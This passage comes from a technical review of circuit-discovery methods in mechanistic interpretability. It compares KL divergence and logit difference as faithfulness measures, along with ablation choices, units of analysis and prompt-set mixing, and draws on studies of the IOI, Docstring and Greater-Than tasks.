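Conmy and colleagues also tried the logit difference in place of KL. Reducing KL always brings the circuit's output closer to the model's, but maximizing the logit difference can push the circuit's value above the model's. In one run that maximized it, the partly pruned model's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the IOI circuit. (Wang and colleagues gave nearly the same figure, but for the full model.) Some small circuits had logit differences above 15, which makes "Mary" more than three million times as probable as "John". Such a circuit favors "Mary" far more strongly than GPT-2 small does, so it is a poor account of how GPT-2 small does the task.

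One remedy is to aim for the model's own score. If F is the logit difference, the rule becomes

|F(H′) − F(G)| − |F(H) − F(G)| < τ.

Conmy and colleagues found this unstable, because whether the search keeps a connection can depend on when it reaches it. Suppose the full model scores 3.56 and a certain connection contributes 1.0. If the pruned model currently scores 5.0, deleting the connection brings it to 4.0, which is closer to the full model's score, so the search removes it. If the pruned model scores 3.5, the same deletion brings it to 2.5, which is further away, so the search keeps the connection at any threshold below 1.

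Maximizing also explains why ACDC never recovered the negative heads with the logit difference, whatever the threshold. Deleting a head that works against the right answer raises the logit difference, so the rule always deletes it. Zhang and Nanda detected both negative heads with the logit difference when they patched one head at a time and counted large effects in either direction, so the measure itself is not the problem. Conmy and colleagues also tried counting effects in either direction, keeping any connection whose removal changed the logit difference by more than τ, but on IOI this did even worse than maximizing.

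Mueller and colleagues score the two aims separately in their benchmark. They build circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. One score is the area under this curve, which rewards methods that find components that help with the task. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which rewards methods whose circuits perform as the model does, including where the model does badly. Both scores use the logit difference, so the second rewards matching the model on that one number, not on the full distribution. In the worked example, a circuit that lacks A has a faithfulness of exactly 1, even though its most probable token is "the".

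A circuit can also match the model's average logit difference while making large errors on individual prompts. If the model's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 5 on one and 1 on the other, both average 3. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) avoids this problem by taking the absolute or squared gap between model and circuit on each prompt before averaging, which gives 2 (absolute) or 4 (squared) here instead of 0. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) lists failures hidden by averages among the known problems with faithfulness scores.

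Ratio scores for single prompts can mislead when the full model's effect is small. Wu and colleagues measure a circuit's error as the distance of its faithfulness from 1. On one sentence testing subject-verb agreement, a circuit of 31 connections had an error of 0.267, but adding more connections raised the error to about 80. Such extreme values usually came from sentences on which the full model barely distinguished the right verbs from the wrong ones. If the model's effect is 0.01, a circuit that misses it by 0.2 has an error of 20, even though its output may be close to the model's.

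A faithfulness score may also fail to pick the circuit that best matches the intact model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) edited known circuits, including those for IOI and the Greater-Than task of continuing a date range, to make pairs of equal-sized circuits. The standard score sometimes ranked the circuit that reproduced the model's behavior less well above the other. The paper attributes this partly to the ablation, which replaces the signals around the circuit and so changes the conditions under which it operates. Restoring selected signals from the intact model corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 cases where the misranking had persisted. Because the paper selected both the cases and the signals, the result shows that altered surroundings can cause misrankings, but not how common such misrankings are.

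### The 2023 comparison

Conmy and colleagues called KL the "least flawed" measure they had tried, and said it worked fairly well on every task except Docstring, where a small model predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. They scored each search method by how well the connections it selected, over a range of thresholds, matched a circuit that people had already found. This score is an AUROC, so 1 is perfect agreement. They compared ACDC with two older methods that they had adapted. Subnetwork Probing learns which components to keep by gradient descent, and the Head Importance Score ranks components by the estimated effect of corrupting each one. The "task measure" in the table is the logit difference for IOI and Docstring and the probability difference for Greater-Than.

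| Search method | Measure | Docstring | Greater-Than | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | KL | 0.982 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| ACDC | Task measure | 0.972 | 0.461 | 0.589 |
| Subnetwork Probing | KL | 0.937 | 0.806 | 0.823 |
| Subnetwork Probing | Task measure | 0.942 | 0.812 | 0.707 |
| Head Importance Score | KL | 0.805 | 0.693 | 0.789 |
| Head Importance Score | Task measure | 0.821 | 0.706 | 0.836 |

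KL does much better than the task measure when ACDC searches on IOI or Greater-Than. With the Head Importance Score, the task measure does slightly better on all three tasks. This is probably because ACDC deletes connections one at a time and can overshoot the model's score, whereas the Head Importance Score ranks components by the size of their effect in either direction. If so, part of KL's apparent robustness comes from how well it suits ACDC.

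The Docstring exception is also less clear than the paper's text implies. When Conmy and colleagues ablated with values from a corrupted prompt, KL scored 0.982, slightly above the logit difference's 0.972. The logit difference scored higher only when they ablated with zeros, at about 0.93 compared with 0.91 for KL.

The circuits differ more. The full Docstring model has a mean logit difference of 0.48 in favor of the right argument. A 34-connection circuit that ACDC found with KL scored −1.7, so it favored wrong arguments, while a 98-connection circuit found with the logit difference scored 0.32. The comparison is unfair because the second circuit is almost three times as large. But the 37-connection circuit used as the correct answer also failed at the task, scoring −1.6, and the KL circuit closely resembled it.

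The comparison is partly circular, because earlier researchers used the logit difference to find the IOI and Docstring circuits, and Conmy and colleagues then used those circuits to judge KL. This might favor the logit difference, so KL's success on IOI is some evidence that it is a good guide for ACDC. But the comparison can't show that KL finds everything it should. A head that makes names likely in general would count as a false positive if the earlier researchers had left it out, even if the model depends on it. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the human circuits probably include unnecessary connections and miss important ones.

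An independent standard would help. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so the true circuit was known. But these transformers output lists of numbers, not probabilities over tokens, so KL does not apply and the tests used squared error instead.

### The case for logit difference

Where measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, mainly because it allows a controlled comparison. To complete an IOI sentence, a model must follow the grammar, predict a name, and choose the right name. Subtracting one name's logit from the other's removes whatever the two names share. A component that raises both logits equally therefore cancels out, even if the researcher hasn't identified it.

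They also argue that the logit difference suits the way a transformer computes. Because each logit is roughly a sum of the components' contributions, a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, but its effect on a probability depends on what the other components contribute. In the worked example, B adds 3 to the logit difference whether or not A is present, but it raises the probability of "Mary" by 63 percentage points if A is present and by 23 if A is not. A component's effect on KL also depends on the other components, which is why the order of deletion mattered above. This argument is strongest for a component's direct effect on the output. Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge that it fails for a component whose own output depends on how far the logits already differ.

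Logit difference and accuracy differ most clearly when many components each contribute a little. If the logit difference falls from 3 to 0.5, most of the preference for "Mary" is gone, but the model still prefers "Mary", so accuracy does not change. The component that then pushes the difference below zero seems responsible for the whole preference. For this reason, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) measures IOI patches by the fraction of the logit difference they remove, and argues that this reflects a patch's success better than the share of answers it flips.

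Raw probability can also miss the negative heads, because a probability that is already near zero cannot fall much further. Zhang and Nanda showed this by running GPT-2 small on corrupted prompts in which the other name was now the right answer, and restoring one head at a time from the original run. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The original name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no head could lower it by more than that. The cutoff was −0.027, and head 11.10 was not detected because its effect was only −0.022. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original name's probability fell to 0.0005, and neither negative head was detectable by probability, though both were still detectable by logit difference.

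But the measures agreed on most of the circuit. With the first kind of corrupted prompt, probability, logit difference and KL each detected three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, and KL also detected both negative heads. These results favor the logit difference over probability, but not over KL.

The choice of measure also affected where Zhang and Nanda located factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They used prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", swapped the subject for another landmark, and restored MLP outputs at different tokens of the subject. Measured by probability, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens. Measured by logit difference, it was only 1.22 times as large. When they corrupted the subject with random noise instead, the ratio was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the choice of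 measure changed which position had the larger effect.

The logit difference can also mislead. Suppose "Mary" and "John" swap logits in the corrupted run, so the difference falls from 3 to −3. If a patch then breaks the model so that every token is equally likely, the difference rises to 0. Zhang and Nanda score a patch by the fraction of the gap between the corrupted and original runs that it closes, which here is (0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.5. The patch seems to restore half the behavior, but it has only removed the preference for "John". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's logit or log-probability separately to catch such cases.

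Heimersheim and Nanda's main objection to KL is that it also tracks "lots of variation we may not care about". Part C is an example, since a preference for "the" over "it" has nothing to do with names. The objection is good when the researcher wants to explain one particular choice, but weaker when the target behavior is everything the model does on a set of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda also call KL a good measure for comparing full outputs. With KL, the researcher doesn't have to choose a wrong token, which helps with a behavior such as refusal, where no single token is the alternative.

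Heimersheim and Nanda expect the choice of measure to matter less when the aim is to confirm a finished circuit, because by then all the measures should agree. The circuit without A is a counterexample, since its logit difference matches the model's exactly but its KL divergence is 0.85.

In some cases the choice of measure hardly matters. *Weight Patching* (2026) studied how models follow instructions and compared KL with a measure of how similar an internal vector was to a reference vector. Both measures picked out nearly the same top 20 heads and top 200 neurons. Neither is a logit difference, though, so the result does not show that the logit difference would have agreed.

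### Numerical errors in KL scores

A practical disadvantage of KL is that PyTorch often miscalculates it when two distributions are very similar, as Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*. Most scores in a circuit search compare similar distributions, because removing one connection from a large model usually changes the output very little.

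The KL divergence between two nearly identical distributions is hard to compute accurately because its terms almost cancel. Suppose P gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, and Q gives them 0.5001 and 0.4999. The two terms in the KL formula are about −0.0001 and +0.0001, and their sum is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Standard 32-bit arithmetic stores each logarithm with an error of up to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is larger than that sum. The computed KL can therefore be far too large, zero or even negative. A common fix is to replace negative values with zero, but this hides the visible errors and leaves the wrong positive values in place.

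Yang and colleagues scored connections one at a time with an existing circuit-discovery library and compared the scores with high-precision values. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%. For GPT-2 medium, they scored a 13% sample of the connections.

| Task and model | Wrong scores, 32-bit | Negative scores, 32-bit | True top 1,000 recovered, 32-bit | True top 1,000 recovered, 16-bit |
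|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 19.3% | 1,449 | 100% | 96.3% |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 45.8% | 3,271 | 100% | 69.8% |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | 58.8% | 4,401 | 100% | 37.5% |

At the default 32-bit precision, rounding errors affect scores below about 10⁻⁶ but not the highest-ranked connections. ACDC's thresholds on IOI, 0.0575 and about 0.004, were thousands of times higher than that, so rounding is unlikely to have changed its main results, though it could change a search that keeps very weak connections. In 16-bit arithmetic, which saves memory, the errors affect even the highest-ranked connections. The larger model is affected more because its scores are typically smaller, with a median of 3 × 10⁻⁸ against 9 × 10⁻⁷ for GPT-2 small.

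Wu and colleagues got infinite KL divergences with Pythia-160M and other models. In theory, softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but a computer rounds a small enough number down to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when a token's logit is more than about 104 below the highest. If the ablated model's probability for a token is zero but the intact model's is not, the KL formula divides by zero. Because of the infinite values, Wu and colleagues reported only logit and probability differences in their main results. Their remaining KL experiments led to no qualitatively different conclusions.

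KL remains usable despite both problems. Yang and colleagues rewrote the calculation so that it works directly from the logits, without first converting them to rounded probabilities, and sums only non-negative terms. With this version, every 32-bit score was correct on all the circuit tasks. In FP16, the 16-bit format used for the table's last column, it recovered at least 99.9% of the true top 1,000 connections on every task. In BF16, a coarser 16-bit format, it recovered 97.6% on IOI in GPT-2 small.

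## The comparison case and the unit of analysis

Every measure in the previous section compares the intact model with an ablated one. Ablating a head means replacing its output with another vector, because later components still read the residual stream and the head's term in that sum must have some value. The experimenter's choice of vector determines which of the head's contributions count as part of the behavior and which remain as background.

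### What each replacement value removes

Let c be a head's average output over a set of comparison prompts. Its output on a prompt x is then c + v(x), where v(x) is the difference from that average. Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation replaces the output with c, which removes only v(x). Resample ablation, also called patching from a corrupted prompt x′, replaces the output with c + v(x′), which keeps c but replaces v(x) with v(x′).

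Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average rather than with zeros, because 0 is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average as a constant offset. Zeroing also gave noisy results. Averaging removes the particular name that a head outputs but keeps "the fact that a head is outputting a name". They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because every IOI sentence repeats a name, and an average over IOI sentences would have kept the information that a name is repeated, which is required for the task. They also averaged within each template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

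The same reasoning applies to patching from a single prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with activations from "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds the parts of the model that distinguish the two people but misses those that make the answer a country, because the answer to both prompts is a country. For IOI, they list several corrupted prompts that trace different things. Changing one name so that no name repeats traces how the model detects repetition. Swapping the two names throughout the sentence traces which name is the answer but not its position, because the answer is still the second name.

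### Six choices and one circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders were the first to state this problem fully, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. They broke an ablation test into six choices, separate from the choice of output measure.

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Heads and MLP layers, neurons, or learned features | Attention heads |
| What to replace | A unit's whole output, one connection, or a whole path from input to output | Whole outputs |
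| Value | Zero, noise, an average, or a value from another prompt | Average over three-name prompts |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those the circuit doesn't use | Only those the circuit doesn't use |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one | Damage a clean run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one choice.

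They then retested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, which had recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Using values from single prompts instead of averages lowered it, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads. Ablating at every token position also lowered it. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit's logit difference was larger than the full model's, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit assigned the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Testing specific connections at specific positions, which was closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, gave a median score well above 100%.

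The result also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two ratios, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had divided the averages, which gave the lower figure in practice too.

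The added term v(x′) can affect accuracy, as it does in tests of a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything in the model with averages, the model named the right sport about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they used values from another prompt instead, accuracy was 0%, because the other prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and the model answered for that athlete. The zero score therefore reflects both the loss of the right answer and the addition of a wrong one.

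*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with several circuits. It also tests optimal ablation, which substitutes a constant learned to keep the output as close as possible to the full model's. The scores have an empty-circuit baseline subtracted, so they are not directly comparable with the original 87%.

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
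| IOI, found by hand (26 heads) | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI, found by ACDC (402 connections) | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Docstring, found by hand (8 heads) | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, found by ACDC (129 connections) | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |

On both tasks, the hand-found circuit's faithfulness is closer to 1 under mean ablation, and the ACDC circuit's is closer under resampling. Which circuit is more faithful therefore depends on the replacement value. ACDC searches with values from corrupted prompts, which may be why its circuits are more faithful when tested with those values.

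A lower score does not always mean a worse match to the model. Under resampling, the hand-found IOI circuit reproduced 40.6% of GPT-2 small's mistakes, compared with 15.2% under mean ablation, but it also made new mistakes on 8.8% of the prompts that the model gets right.

There seems to be no fixed way to convert one kind of score into another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used averages to test Docstring circuits that had been found with corrupted-prompt values. Accuracy fell to 0.00 for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

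### A connection that carries only position

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so it is hard to tell which of these tests is right. Miller and colleagues therefore turned to X-Proportion, one of the two tiny compiled transformers that Conmy and colleagues had used.

X-Proportion reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The first MLP layer marks which letters are "x", and a single attention head in the second layer averages those marks over the positions up to the current one. This requires each letter's position, which is the only information the head uses from its direct connection to the input.

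Now suppose an experimenter uses resample ablation, replacing what this connection carries with its value on another sequence, such as z, w, w, y, x. The letters change but their positions don't, so the head receives the same positional information and the output does not change. The best circuit therefore leaves the connection out. Zero ablation destroys the positional information, so the head can no longer tell which letters came earlier, and the best circuit has to include the connection. Mean ablation would preserve the information if the average were taken separately at each position, but not if it were taken over all positions.

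Conmy and colleagues had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, which is correct for zero ablation, but they had searched with corrupted-prompt values. ACDC's AUROC was then only 0.679 on X-Proportion and 0.200 on the other compiled model, which reverses a sequence. When they searched with zeros instead, ACDC scored 1.000 on both. Miller and colleagues kept the corrupted-prompt values and removed from the true circuit the connections that resampling doesn't require. ACDC then recovered both circuits perfectly, as did the versions of Subnetwork Probing and the Head Importance Score that they had adapted to rank individual connections. The low scores had come from using one ablation method for the search and another to define the true circuit, not from a weakness in the search.

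### Whether choosing to output a name is part of the task

According to Miller and colleagues, the choice of ablation in a study of IOI should depend on what the circuit is meant to explain. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides the next word is a name, and mean ablation if the question is how the model picks the right name once it is going to output one.

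Both are reasonable things to explain. "Finishing the sentence with the right name" seems to include the decision to output a name. The procedure Wang and colleagues describe only selects among the names, and their choice of background matches that description.

But zero ablation is not enough on its own, because the output measure also has to detect the decision. For example, Zhang and Nanda imagined a head that raises the logit of every name equally whenever a sentence calls for one.

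| Replacement value | Change in logit difference | Change in KL |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | No | Yes |
| Value from a sentence with three other names | No | No |
| Value from a sentence that calls for an object | No | Yes |

Logit difference misses this head under every replacement. KL divergence detects it, but only if the replacement removes the boost. Patching from a three-name sentence leaves the boost in place, so KL divergence then misses any component that behaves the same way on all such sentences.

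The last row is probably a better way to study the decision than zero ablation. A sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave Mary a bottle of" calls for an object instead of a name, but keeps the people and the setting. Zeroing the head would also remove everything else it contributes to English sentences. The object sentence ends differently, so a researcher would still need other comparisons to separate the decision from the grammar.

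### How much the prompts leave undefined

Miller and colleagues conclude from X-Proportion that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit, and that the ablation partly determines the task. The first claim is hard to dispute, because each of the two X-Proportion circuits is exactly right under one kind of replacement, and nothing in the letter sequences favors either circuit.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes a principled way to pick one value. It replaces a component A with the constant a\* that gives the lowest average loss. Among all replacements that carry no information about the input, this one does the least damage. The paper calls any damage beyond this minimum spoofing, because the replacement feeds misleading information to later components. Zero, mean and resample ablation can all cause spoofing, so on this view their disagreements are partly error,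 and a\* gives the "unique" answer.

The optimal constant is unique only once the researcher has chosen the prompts and the loss. The X-Proportion question also arises here in a new form, because the constant can be one vector for the whole sequence, which destroys the positional information, or a separate vector for each position, which can preserve it. Optimal ablation is a good way to reduce accidental damage, but the researcher still has to decide whether position is part of the task.

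The claim that the ablation determines the task is right for X-Proportion but too broad as a general rule. Miller and colleagues also found that the IOI score rose steadily as they averaged over more three-name prompts. It would be odd to say that the task changed each time, since a small sample just gives a worse estimate of the average.

Ablation also changes the conditions in which the surviving components operate, which *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* calls context distortion. The KL score sometimes rated the worse of two equal-sized circuits as better, and how often it did so depended on the replacement value. For the Greater-Than task, this happened in 4.4% of pairs of altered circuits under resampling, 6.2% under mean ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation. But when one of the pair was the published IOI circuit, the error rate was 33.9% under mean ablation and 3.9% under zero ablation.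 These comparisons somewhat favor resampling, because the paper determined which circuit was worse by comparing the circuits' answers under resampling.

A difference between the results of two ablations counts as a difference in task when the researcher can say what information one ablation preserves and the other removes, such as position or the decision to output a name. If the researcher can't, sampling error and distortion are equally good explanations for the difference.

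The evidence is mixed on how often the choice matters in trained models. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that see examples of addition in which every answer is one too high, and continue the pattern. Ablating certain heads made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the researchers replaced each head's output with zero, an average, or its output on a matching ordinary problem. But they had already found these heads before this test, so it does not show that a search with each replacement value would find the same ones.

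*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched for circuits that detect repeated segments in ESM-3, a model trained on protein sequences, and repeated the search using each of four ways to corrupt the input. The choice of corruption affected how compact the circuit was more than it affected the underlying mechanism.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, present their results as evidence of instability, but some of those results also fit that pattern. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a search that used averages as replacement values kept 28 connections, and one that used values from corrupted prompts kept 16. The index was 0.571, or 16/28, so every connection in the smaller circuit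 was also in the larger one. Both circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of prompts. Here the replacement value changed how much of one structure the search kept.

Taking the averages separately at each position made a larger difference. The resulting circuit had 33 connections, only 14 of which were among the 28, and it disagreed with the model on 41% of prompts. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors, and the circuits changed with the strength of the noise. They describe varying the strength as "changing the experimental question", since weak noise identifies the components that respond to small deviations and strong noise identifies those that respond to large ones.

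### Heads, layers and neurons

The choice of units also sets a background. Wang and colleagues never ablated MLP layers when they tested their circuit, so its 26 heads always ran alongside 12 intact MLP layers. In a separate check, removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. The IOI circuit is therefore an account of what the heads do, given that the MLP layers are working. (Whether a test keeps whole units or only selected connections matters too: Bayat Makou and colleagues found that it can change a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.)

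Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how far the choice of units affects what a circuit can explain. They asked whether a circuit is consistent, meaning the same units recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that removing it harms its own task more than others. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: IOI, addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about colors in a passage, and two sets of science exam questions.

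For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the units kept for at least half of the examples. They scored units with two methods, EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each unit, and RelP, which uses a modified gradient. They did all this twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as units (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with individual MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208).

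Reuse is the average share of an example's own circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity was measured by removing each circuit and testing accuracy on 200 new examples. If removing task A's circuit lowers accuracy on A by 60 points, and removing the other tasks' circuits lowers it by an average of 31, the specificity gap is 29.

| | Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP layers, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
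|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and layers are consistent but hardly specific to a task, while circuits of neurons have the opposite problem. The head and layer circuits were still hardly specific when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, so the lack of specificity does not seem to arise just because zero ablation removes what all the tasks have in common.

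Part of the result for the two Gemma models follows from the number of MLP layers and the size of the circuits. The smaller set of units in Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers, and a circuit for one example contains 24 units. For addition, almost all of the 24 units EAP-IG selected were MLP layers. Any two circuits built this way must be nearly identical, and removing either would disable most tasks. This does not explain why the Llama and Qwen models had gaps of at most 2.7 points under zero ablation, since their circuits contained many more heads. RelP, however, gave the Gemma models gaps of about 13 points.

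Changing the scoring method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and layers had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

The overlap between tasks may reflect how the models work rather than a failure of the method. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 units, 14 of them MLP layers, and these may do general work that any task needs. If so, a list of heads and layers can correctly describe what the model uses for addition without showing what distinguishes addition from other tasks. Someone who wants to disable only one behavior needs the specificity that neurons offer. But a neuron circuit covers so little of what the model uses on each example that it is a poor general description of how the model does the task.

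Li and Subramani also tried sparse features in Gemma 2 2B. A separate network learns these units, with the aim that only a few are active at once and each has a recognizable meaning. The features behaved much like neurons, with a mean reuse of 17.3% against 9.4%, and specificity gaps of 28.3% and 29.7% of the original accuracy.

IOI was an exception to the specificity of neurons, because removing its shared neurons left accuracy unchanged. Removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the IOI examples also left accuracy at 100%. But removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, making that name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that identify the indirect object differ between sentences. This may also explain why removing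 the shared neurons had no effect on accuracy.

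## The prompt set: one task label, one mechanism or several

Li and Subramani found that examples of the same task share few of their important neurons, so a single "IOI circuit" may combine what a model does on some sentences with what it does on others. Most automated searches can't reveal this because they average each connection's score over all the prompts and build one circuit from the connections with the highest averages. Rai and colleagues show that this procedure can merge several mechanisms into one circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues show the opposite error, where a search returns many different circuits for what seems to be one computation.

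### Mixing two tasks on purpose

Rai and colleagues began with a prompt set that they knew mixed two tasks, entity binding and addition. In entity binding, a model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to complete "Box D contains the". They used three sets of 600 prompts, one with only entity binding, one with only additions such as "10 + 50 =", and one split evenly between the tasks. For each set, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the top 5% of the model's connections. The table shows each circuit's faithfulness on new prompts.

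| Prompts used in the search | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's own circuit explains the other task, but the circuit found on the mixture does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. A researcher who believed that the 600 prompts were all one task would not discover the mistake from the mixture circuit's score.

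Of the mixture circuit's connections, 28% are in both dedicated circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixture circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's connections, yet it matches the addition circuit's score. Five percent of the model's connections is about 50,000, which is evidently enough to contain more than one mechanism.

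The merging does not always happen. With EAP, which estimates each connection's effect more crudely than EAP-IG, the mixture circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it mostly left out the latter. With EAP-IG, every mixture circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, across all ten combinations of model and task pair.

### Variants of the same task

Rai and colleagues then wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the word order, for example, or the number of people, or replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y". They found a circuit for each variant and ran transfer tests between variants that differed in one respect. If f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ) is the faithfulness of variant i's circuit on variant j's prompts, the shortfall is

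Δ(i→j) = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ).

This compares the borrowed circuit with the one found for those prompts. To estimate how large a shortfall could arise by chance, they scored the same circuit on 2,000 pairs of random resamples of its test prompts. They set the noise floor at the gap that 95% of the pairs stayed below. The median floor was 5.6 points (one point is 0.01 of faithfulness). A transfer counted as failed if its shortfall was above the larger of the two variants' floors.

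| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

(The counts cover up to three models per task. In sequence completion, a list of names repeats and the model continues it.)

The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the strongest evidence that one label can cover different mechanisms. Three compare IOI prompts that use names with IOI prompts that use letters, one pair in each model. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scores 0.56 on the letter prompts, where the circuit for letters scores 0.83. On the name prompts, the circuit for letters scores 0.60 and the circuit for names scores 0.73. Another three come from entity binding with eight boxes and differ in which list item the model has to recall. The last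 compares IOI prompts with three people to IOI prompts with an extra sentence.

The noise floors include only the variation that comes from the choice of test prompts. They leave out how much a circuit would change if the search were repeated on new prompts, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

### Grouping prompts before the search

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching. For each prompt, they score every connection and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total score. They compress each prompt's set into 20 numbers and use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group prompts with similar numbers. They then run the usual search separately on each group.

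The algorithm separates tasks well. When it was run without task labels on mixed prompts from two to four tasks, every group it produced contained prompts from only one task, in all three models.

Grouping works less well within a task. For all seven pairs that fail in both directions, the two variants fell mostly into different groups. The groups' circuits showed a clear boundary between the variants in four of the seven pairs and a weaker one in a fifth. Random groups of the same sizes showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, grouping was not consistently better than random splitting. These results also depended on telling the algorithm how many variants to expect. Without that number, it typically made ten groups where there were two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses to test, not as discovered mechanisms.

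Bayat Makou and colleagues give a reason to doubt the method's assumption that prompts with different patterns of important connections use different mechanisms.

### Different circuits for one computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the same five words again. The model should continue with the target word. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the Pythia models' training text, and added a control condition that drew on all four bands. They then ran ACDC on three separate draws of prompts per condition in each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

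These circuits look specialized when compared by their connections. In the four larger models, rare words give larger circuits than common ones, and in all five models, circuits from the same band overlap more than circuits from different bands. But the difference in overlap is small. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index is 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so drawing new words from the same band changes the circuit almost as much as switching to another band.

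To find out whether the differences matter, they took the connections that appear in all five conditions, called the universal core, and added the connections that appear in only one. They then calculated

transfer efficiency = (average gain in accuracy on the other conditions) / (gain on the condition the connections came from).

A transfer efficiency of 1 means the added connections help equally in every condition, and a value near 0 means they help only in their own. In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, for a transfer efficiency of 0.97. The same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 0.010. The lowest transfer efficiency was 0.81, in the smallest model, which is poor at the task. Connections that seem specific to rare words therefore help almost as much with common ones.

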